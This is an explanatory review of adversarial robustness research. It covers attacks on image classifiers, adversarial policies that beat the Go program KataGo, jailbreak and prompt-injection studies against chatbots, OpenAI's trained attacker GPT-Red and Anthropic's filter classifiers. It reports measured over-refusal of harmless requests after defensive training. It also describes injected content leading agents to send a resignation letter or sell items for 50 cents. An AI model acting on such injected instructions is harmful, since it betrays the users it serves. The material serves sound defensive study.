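Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, for example, leaves the object recognisable to a person, but it can change a pixel on the edge between a black area and a white one from fully black to fully white. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 allows about one thirty-second of that change, so a network's robust accuracy under the limit gives no assurance about rotated pictures. The same is true of the optimised snow in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*.

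An attacker can get outside the training range just by using a different measure of distance. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker changes each of them by 8/255, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. Switching only three of the numbers from 0 to 1 gives about the same distance, but training that limits each change to 8/255 never includes such an image. Athalye and colleagues note, citing earlier experiments, that this kind of training gives only limited robustness under other distance measures, and their remark also applies to Mądry and colleagues' defence.

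This failure needs a different remedy from obfuscated gradients, because the measurement was right but the threat model was too narrow. A better attack within the old limit would not reveal it. Developers can widen the threat model to include rotations or snow and train again, but they have to think of each kind of change first. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes robustness within a fixed distance as necessary but not sufficient, and observes that the vast majority of research has stayed with that narrow problem.

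### Whether testing has improved

Opinions in 2025 were mostly gloomy. Rando and colleagues wrote that even robustness to small changes remained largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lacked rigour. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) says that later tests broke most defences that came without proofs, often with attacks that already existed when the defence was published, but it credits the evaluation guidelines of those years with making tests substantially more reliable.

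Both views seem right. A specialist can now assess an image defence quickly; Carlini says in his talk that it takes him about two days. Authors and reviewers are less dependable. Sabre was the second defence in two years that the same conference accepted despite a clearly flawed evaluation, and Carlini suspects that reviewers find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a small improvement. AutoAttack, the standard test suite, has not solved the problem. Sabre's inventors ran it and thought that this covered adaptive attacks.

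Carlini also argues that real progress on CIFAR-10 levelled off after 2020. This is a little harsh, since the best published scores kept rising until 2023. But they stayed far below the roughly 90% that he says the earlier trend would have produced by the time of his talk.

### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this with language models that could read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and added 24 from a self-study course, which use similar ideas in clean, simple code. An attack succeeded if it cut the network's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

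General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a specialised agent that first got the defence running, then obtained usable gradients, tried a one-step attack, and extended it to many steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this agent broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 real defences, though a figure caption in the paper gives 9. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the real defences.

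Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form and obtained slopes for 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. The agent also struggled with defences that had obfuscated gradients, where it could take steps along the slope without getting closer to an adversarial example, and it never found the right fix. Giving the models a published paper that explained how to break the defence made no significant difference.

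The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so an agent that worked well could re-test the whole literature for a few thousand dollars at most. These scores come from models of early 2025, and 21% is probably a poor guide to what current agents can do. Carlini and colleagues point out that success rates on a standard software-repair benchmark had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year.

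## Go programs retrained against known exploits

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences against a known exploit and beat all three with newly trained attackers. Robustness looks easier to achieve in Go than in image classification, for reasons the paper sets out. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, so there is no dispute about which changes to the input should be allowed. The game is also adversarial by nature, and the best programs already play far better than any person.

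The exploit came from an earlier paper by much of the same team, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). The exploit targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

### Cyclic groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and then removes the group from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Much of the skill is judging which groups are alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture them however play continues.

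A cyclic group is one whose stones join up into a closed ring, with enemy stones inside. The exploit works like this:

1. The adversary builds a small group and lets the victim surround it, so that the victim's stones form a ring.
2. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. The victim could still rescue the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary occupies the last empty point next to the ring and removes all of it, which usually decides the game.

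Tseng and colleagues think an amateur would find the rescue in step 3 almost every time, because the small group has few empty points around it and no way out. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program's estimate stays high for many moves after its position is beyond saving.

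### How to train an adversary

To choose a move, KataGo first uses a neural network, which learned by playing against itself, to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning. It then searches through ways the game might continue, and each step of the search is called a visit. Without search, the 2022 version that Wang and colleagues attacked plays like one of Europe's top hundred players, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

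Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run a copy of KataGo and see what its network outputs for any position, but cannot read the weights. The victim stays frozen throughout. The attacker trains a second, much smaller network as follows:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays whole games against the victim. It loses nearly all of them at first. It can still learn from the defeats, because KataGo's training method also makes a network predict details such as which player will end up owning each point.
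2. When the adversary searches ahead, it has to anticipate the victim's replies. A program that trains against itself uses its own network for this. The adversary queries the victim's network instead, so its search can find lines of play that only this opponent would fall for.
3. The adversary learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat the victim and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a harder opponent. Wang and colleagues went from early versions of KataGo to the latest one, and then gave that one more and more search.

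The first adversary exploited a scoring rule rather than using rings. Under the rules KataGo followed, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary secured one corner free of KataGo's stones, left its own stones scattered through KataGo's territory, and got KataGo to pass. It then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo.

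Wang and colleagues patched this by hand, with a rule that KataGo may not pass until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. A new adversary trained against the patched program found the cyclic exploit, but none of its wins came from the passing trick, so the patch had worked. The rule forbids the losing move outright, whereas retraining gives a network examples, and it may or may not learn the right lesson from them.

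The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits. The adversary did about as well with the patch removed, winning 97.3% at 4,096 visits. KataGo improved only slowly with more search. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

Training it took 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a single V100 graphics processor running for a day). Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues put it at 10% because they have a higher estimate of the computing used for KataGo.

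### Superhuman on average

The cyclic adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues had wanted this circular result because it shows that the adversary won by exploiting a particular weakness. An attacker who trained a stronger Go program would have learned nothing about KataGo's flaws.

People can use the exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

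An ordinary match gives a sense of how large that is. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought even one win would be a success, and that some analysts had suggested a person might need six stones. It describes calm, territorial play in the deciding game, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes a well-timed fight in the centre of the board in the game before it. The comparison is rough because Shin and Pelrine played different versions of KataGo under different conditions, but Shin won narrowly with a two-stone head start, while Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones.

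Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but an opponent that loses to amateurs should win no games, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing. Human players did better. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and others have used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

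KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

### What would count as a robust Go program

Go has no equivalent of the pixel limit in image research, so Tseng and colleagues propose three standards of their own.

A program is human-robust if it never loses a game that an ordinary competent player could have saved. More exactly, a program fails this test if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to such a player, and that player, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better.

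Another standard is the cost of building an attacker. For a program π that spends a fixed amount of computing on each move, they define its robustness at level p as

the least training compute that yields an adversary which beats π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games

where the adversary may spend no more per move than π does. At p = 50% this can never exceed the cost of training π itself, because a copy of π wins half its games against π. A program is therefore weak by this standard if someone can beat it half the time for a small share of what it cost to train. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so each successful attack only shows that the minimum is no higher than what that attack cost.

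Another test measures how much extra search a program needs to overcome an attack. The baseline is how much extra search it needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If it needs more than that to beat the adversary, the added search is not correcting the mistake efficiently.

### Training on hand-written positions

In December 2022, after an early version of Wang and colleagues' paper had appeared, KataGo's developers began training the program against the cyclic exploit. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the exploit was already under way. Online players kept finding other cyclic positions, and as the developers added those, the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

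The retraining stopped the original adversary. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games when KataGo had 32 visits, and only about 6% when KataGo had no search. Wang and colleagues then trained the same adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks. It learned a slightly different cyclic attack and won 47% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received at least twice as much of the special training.

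| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the special training | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
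| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The shares in the last column include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that an attacker started from. Every attacker in the table used 600 visits per move.

In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo places a stone that lets the adversary capture two of KataGo's stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but the adversary has arranged the board so that doing this would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo's position collapses. A person would defend by not offering the two stones. The blunder is odd because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids, and the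 gift would gain nothing even without the rule.

Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from a very early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to use rings, so that it would explore more widely. They estimate that this KataGo network becomes superhuman at 64 visits, so it is comfortably superhuman at 512. But the gift attack weakened faster than the cyclic attacks as KataGo searched more.

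In February 2024, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training data. Both patches worked. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the December cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then returned to the May 2023 adversary and trained it against the newly patched network for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. This produced the attack in the last two rows of the table. Its win rate was still climbing when they stopped training.

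The figures of 47%, 65% and 75% at 4,096 visits come from different adversaries with different training histories, so the rise does not show that KataGo was getting worse. The last adversary also did better than its predecessor against the December network at high visits. Retraining did make attacks harder, since none of these adversaries matched the original 97%. The December cyclic adversary also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that it had fewer weaknesses left to exploit.

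The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 92%, for a retrained cyclic adversary, but omits the number of visits KataGo had. KataGo presumably searched less in those games than in the cyclic results in the table, because none of those exceeds 75% against a retrained network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers patched attacks as people happened to find them. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could run the whole cycle privately, round after round, until no attacks were left. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and in each round did two things:

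1. They trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary. About 18% of its games were against that adversary, and in the rest it played itself to keep up its general strength.
2. They froze the new victim and trained the adversary against it, until it won most games at a chosen level of search or ran out of budget.

The victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on. It also stayed resistant to earlier adversaries, probably because their games remained in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play terrible Go. In the ninth round, it stayed around 97% throughout training.

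Every adversary in the series used a ring, but the details varied. One put a very large group inside it. Others reversed the usual order, claiming territory first and letting the victim invade and close the ring. The last built a small diamond of stones and let the victim box it in. To a person, these are all the same trick, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the rest, but the victim had to learn each version more or less separately.

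After nine rounds, the final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and all its predecessors used 26% as much compute as training the victim. The introduction gives a 90% win rate for this adversary, again without stating the number of visits, but that figure must refer to a victim with less search than these two. The adversary had never faced more than 512 visits in training, so its attack also worked against a much stronger opponent than the one it trained against.

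This adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the victim, which arguably gave it an advantage that real attackers lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another that saw only the finished victim, starting from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. Its attack also relies on a ring. It lets the victim build the ring out of connections that are usually very secure, then threatens to cut one of them. When the victim protects that connection, it fills the ring's own last empty neighbour and loses the whole ring. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits with about 5% of the victim's compute. After 500 GPU-days it was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the unpatched KataGo.

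At 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of its games. A second outside adversary, which began from the finished cyclic attack, similarly won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The unpatched network had lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, so nine rounds of training gave it real protection against an outsider with a modest budget.

The protection also came with weaker ordinary play. The final victim lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from, with both using 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues knowingly accepted some loss of strength by devoting so much of the training to strange opponents, though the rules of Go don't force such a trade-off.

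### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks probably all use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on large rings. A vision transformer, which can combine information from any parts of the board directly, might not have this problem.

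No strong Go program used a vision transformer, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. At 32,768 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The project's web page *Vision transformer* rates it just short of superhuman.

The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. After further training it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again with rings. The adversary's full training used more than four times as much compute as the transformer's, though most of that went into the original attack on KataGo, and the further training alone used less than the transformer's. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability, and suspect that self-play training is. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

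Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, interleaved convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, the resulting network was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable.

KataGo itself has since moved toward transformers. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them, though the playing program could not yet run them. A transformer network for general use followed. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the network plays significantly better at the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. These are gains in average strength, and the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a good reason not to assume that the new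 network has also fixed the weakness to rings.

### What attack and defence cost

Each known attack took little compute to stop. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The least compute used for any defence was 8 GPU-days, compared with 238 for any attack. Tseng and colleagues find this hopeful because training against enough different attacks might produce a program that resists them all. The obstacle is the compute needed to find those attacks.

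Generating enough attacks to train against is much harder in Go than in image classification. Mądry and colleagues' network trained on a fresh attack for every image in every pass through the data, while the final Go program had trained against only nine adversaries. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding faster ways to generate varied attacks, training a program against a population of different opponents, and letting a deployed program keep learning while it is under attack.

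Wang and colleagues had also raised the possibility that, with much more retraining, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing to be practical, even if exploits still existed. The evidence is mixed. Winning a given share of games took more computing against the retrained networks than against the original. But the attack on the May 2024 network shows that an attacker may need little computing if it can start from an earlier adversary.

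None of the defended programs met the standard of human robustness. Against the strongest adversaries, they also needed more additional search than they would have needed to beat copies of themselves. Extra search was efficient against the gift attack and the outside adversary that fell to 4%. A developer who can run thousands of visits per move therefore has a working defence against some attacks, but a poor one against the best cyclic attacks.

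It is harder to judge how far to trust the 4%, because adversaries improve erratically during training. The original cyclic adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even against heavy search. The outside adversary stalled late in its training, and Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether it had reached its limit or was about to improve just as suddenly.

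A stalled attack can make a victim look closer to secure than it is. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries did badly once the victim had 16 visits or more, but the ninth adversary later beat all three of those victims, even at high visit counts.

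## Chatbots trained against known jailbreaks

Developers teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests mostly by example. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair each harmful request with a written refusal and train the model to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply, a person or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call both methods refusal training.

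When a jailbreak works, developers can likewise add it and its variants to the prompts that the model is trained to refuse. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), the examples come from human red-teamers, language models prompted to write attacks, and attacks on products already in use. These collections are small, so a model can learn to resist the patterns they contain while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

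Researchers working on image models could at least define the changes a network should withstand, but nobody can list every way to word a harmful request. Refusal training therefore depends on the model generalising from a few examples of each kind of harm.

### Rephrased requests

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested whether chatbots still refuse harmful requests that are simply reworded as questions about the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote 100 harmful requests, drawn from ten categories, 20 times each, and an attack counted as successful if any of the 20 rewrites got an unsafe reply. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 1% of the direct requests, but the attack succeeded on 88% of them, and a single rewrite was enough 57% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure rose from 0% to 53% with 20 rewrites.

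Another language model classified the replies as safe or unsafe, and the results depended on which model was the judge. GPT-4o's figure was 65% with one alternative judge and 73% with another. Image research doesn't have this problem, because a label is either right or wrong.

The experiment also included an older attack called GCG, which uses optimisation to compute a string of text that makes a model comply. Strings computed on a different model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. According to the same judge, rephrasing also worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o. It worked on 98% of requests to R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG.

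Andriushchenko and Flammarion then patched GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 rephrased versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. To keep it from refusing everything, they mixed in ordinary conversations in varying proportions. They also measured how often it refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Success rate of rephrased requests | Harmless requests refused |
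|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch worked on harmful requests that the model had not seen in training, as long as they took the form used in training. The patched model also refused many more harmless questions, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would probably improve this trade-off.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed to do little better. Rephrasing succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview, although many of the replies were less useful to an attacker.

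All of these models are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra, released in September 2026, refused a high proportion of them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so training against the same attackers does not fully explain the result. However, none of the prompts had been written to defeat Astra itself.

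### Attacks designed for each defence

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest test of chatbot defences against adaptive attacks, covering twelve published ones. Three add or rearrange instructions in the prompt, three train the model, four use separate filters, and two check for tampering by using a test that is meant to be hidden from the attacker.

Their attacks came from four families, all of which repeat the same loop: propose some attacks, try them on the defended model, score the results, and use the best to produce the next batch.

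- Gradient attacks adapt the methods used on images. Text is made of separate units that an attacker can't shift by a tiny amount, so the slope is only a rough guide, and Nasr and colleagues found these attacks unreliable.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write better attacks, using its success against the target as the reward.
- Search attacks keep a pool of promising attempts and have a language model produce variations on them.
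- Human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, the team picked the attack they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the papers introducing most of them had reported success rates near zero.

All three defences that train the model failed. They had been trained on attacks generated with a mixture of hand-written rules and optimisation. Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark against the reinforcement-learning attack. MetaSecAlign protects agents, chatbots that can take actions such as sending email, from prompt injection. The search attack succeeded against it 96% of the time, compared with a reported 2% for a fixed set of attacks. StruQ also targets prompt injection, and the reinforcement-learning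 attack succeeded against it in every case tested. Most of the successful attacks on these defences used text that posed as instructions from the system itself.

Nasr and colleagues link these failures to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on fixed or weak attacks also failed. They say training produces meaningful robustness only if it keeps optimising new attacks against the current model, as Mądry and colleagues' training did, and only against the kinds of attack it searches over.

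The failure of Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defences, suggests that generating attacks during training isn't enough by itself. Data Sentinel is a language model that detects prompt injections. Its developers fine-tuned it with a minimax objective like the one used for image classifiers, and reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case. They do not say whether weak training attacks were the reason, as they were with the early image classifiers.

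Strong attacks on text also take a lot of computation. To produce one string of about 20 tokens, GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the target at each step, or 256,000 queries in total. Mądry and colleagues needed only seven gradient steps to attack an image during training. Schwinn and colleagues noted in early 2025 that automated attacks usually fell well short of 100% success even on undefended chatbots. A developer who trained against such attacks could easily think the model was robust when the attacks were just weak.

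Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates aren't comparable across defences, because they used each original paper's test. An attack on Circuit Breakers had to obtain harmful information, whereas one on StruQ only had to make the model print a set phrase. The 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers and the 96% against MetaSecAlign therefore don't show that Circuit Breakers is weaker. The rates do show that the original tests were far too easy, but they give little indication of how much computing power an attack needs, since the team assumed an attacker with a great deal of it and did not try to find the minimum.

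### Training an attacker

A developer can train a language model to write attacks instead of running a compute-intensive search for each one. Once trained, the model can produce new attacks for many different situations.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a system for Atlas, a browser in which a chatbot can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the browser agent. The attacker could test draft attacks in a simulator and see the agent's actions and its private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one simulated case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

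When the attacker found a new class of exploit, OpenAI trained the agent against it, concentrating on attacks that still worked. One round of this training produced a new version of the agent, which OpenAI released to all Atlas users in December 2025. The company also used these exploits to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after the retraining, and according to the news site Tech Digest, a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

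### GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues scaled this approach up at OpenAI. Their attacker, GPT-Red, trained alongside a group of defender models, with about as much computing as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. For prompt injections planted in outside material, a round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The system picks a task for a defender, such as answering email, and a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text.
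2. GPT-Red receives a goal, for example to make the defender send simulated private data to a stranger.
3. It writes a draft, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises. It can do this only a limited number of times.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, such as changes to material that a real outsider could not have touched.
5. The defender carries on with its task, with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes what the user asked for.
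6. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

The rule in step 5 prevents a defender from doing well by refusing everything. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, kept its general abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it, so the cycle of exploit and patch repeated many times within one training run. Defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against attackers with fixed weights. Attackers facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders, which rewarded GPT-Red for finding the particular weaknesses of each.

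GPT-Red eases the bottleneck in the Go experiments because it can write a new attack for each new task without further training. It also works outside its training environments. In one test, it practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

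### How far the training carried over

OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red for about six months before GPT-5.6. To see whether the resistance extended to harder attacks, Wallace and colleagues split a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and all tasks in which an agent writes software, out of training to use as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every test and 89% in the best. Some of the shortfall comes from grading errors and ambiguous cases, which can keep any model below 100%.

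GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6, did better when the test also included GPT-Red's weaker attempts. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that Sol fails on 0.05% of direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. One class of direct attack that had worked on GPT-5.1 over 95% of the time worked on Sol less than 10% of the time. Indirect injections, which arrive through web pages, emails or files, succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a rate of 3.77% for Sol, citing an update to OpenAI's system card, and notes that the results come from OpenAI's own tests.

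Wallace and colleagues also replayed a fixed set of attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. In a better test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition's scenarios and could query GPT-5.6 and revise them. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

That result is much stronger evidence than passing fixed tests, as StruQ and MetaSecAlign did, but the test was easier for the defender than the ones that broke the patched versions of KataGo. The Go adversaries had trained further against the patched program, whereas GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks. GPT-Red could adjust each attack to the new model, but it had not trained against that model.

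OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra. On the indirect injection tests introduced with GPT-5.6, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and on direct injections it reached 99.99%. These figures are averages over single attempts, but a real attacker may try many times. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 98% of the time at the older rate and 19% of the time at the newer one. Real attempts are not independent, so this gives only a sense of scale, but it does show that an improvement from 96% to nearly 100% can matter a good deal to an attacker.

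Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, wrote in June 2026 that training had made these attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage. In the case he was discussing, 6,000 attempts had failed, but he did not think this guaranteed that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

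### Jailbreaks in 2026

The results for jailbreaks are less complete. GPT-Red had less training on them than on prompt injection, and success is harder to score. A program can check whether a chatbot revealed a secret number, but for jailbreaks Wallace and colleagues had to use written criteria to judge how close a reply came to the most harmful possible answer. They also had to reject attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the model to translate it, since these gave the user nothing new.

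OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that new ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6 performed about as well as recent predecessors against attackers that could change tactics over a conversation. OpenAI tested the new versions at their lowest reasoning setting and called the results directional rather than definitive. So months of progress on prompt injection had not obviously made these versions harder to jailbreak.

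Astra did improve on this kind of test. OpenAI describes the attackers as quite different from those used in training, and it counted a success only if the model withstood every attempt in a series. The result is better evidence of generalisation than the result on the fixed set of prompts, because the attackers could respond to Astra's answers.

OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the classifier safeguards that protect its deployed models. It also searches for universal jailbreaks, and reports that an automated search on GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, 13 times what the original cyclic adversary in Go required, and on faster chips. OpenAI planned to keep searching after release, and to reproduce, patch and retest each reported jailbreak.

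## Classifiers placed around chatbots and patched after a bypass

Unlike refusal training, a classifier safeguard leaves the chatbot unchanged, and it can block a dangerous reply even after a jailbreak has worked on the chatbot. When someone gets past the classifier, developers can retrain it separately, which is usually quicker than retraining the chatbot.

### How developers build the filter

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, has published a detailed design. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the steps:

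1. The developers write rules in plain language, which they call a constitution. It lists content to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies in every category.
3. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
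4. They train two filters on the labelled examples and on a stock of harmless queries. One filter reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the chatbot's reply.
5. They set a threshold, the score above which a filter blocks.

The output filter works while the chatbot is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful, and it cuts the reply off if the estimate passes the threshold. Its training minimises

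L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE( y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_T′) ), summed over every position T′

where y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, t₁ … t_T′ are the tokens so far, and BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate p departs from y. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets how much it counts. Because the sum covers every position, the filter does best if it recognises a harmful reply early.

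A lower classifier threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests. For a later version, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks without raising refusals by more than 0.5 percentage points on a set of ordinary conversations.

### Testing the first version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. Each participant tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None succeeded, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

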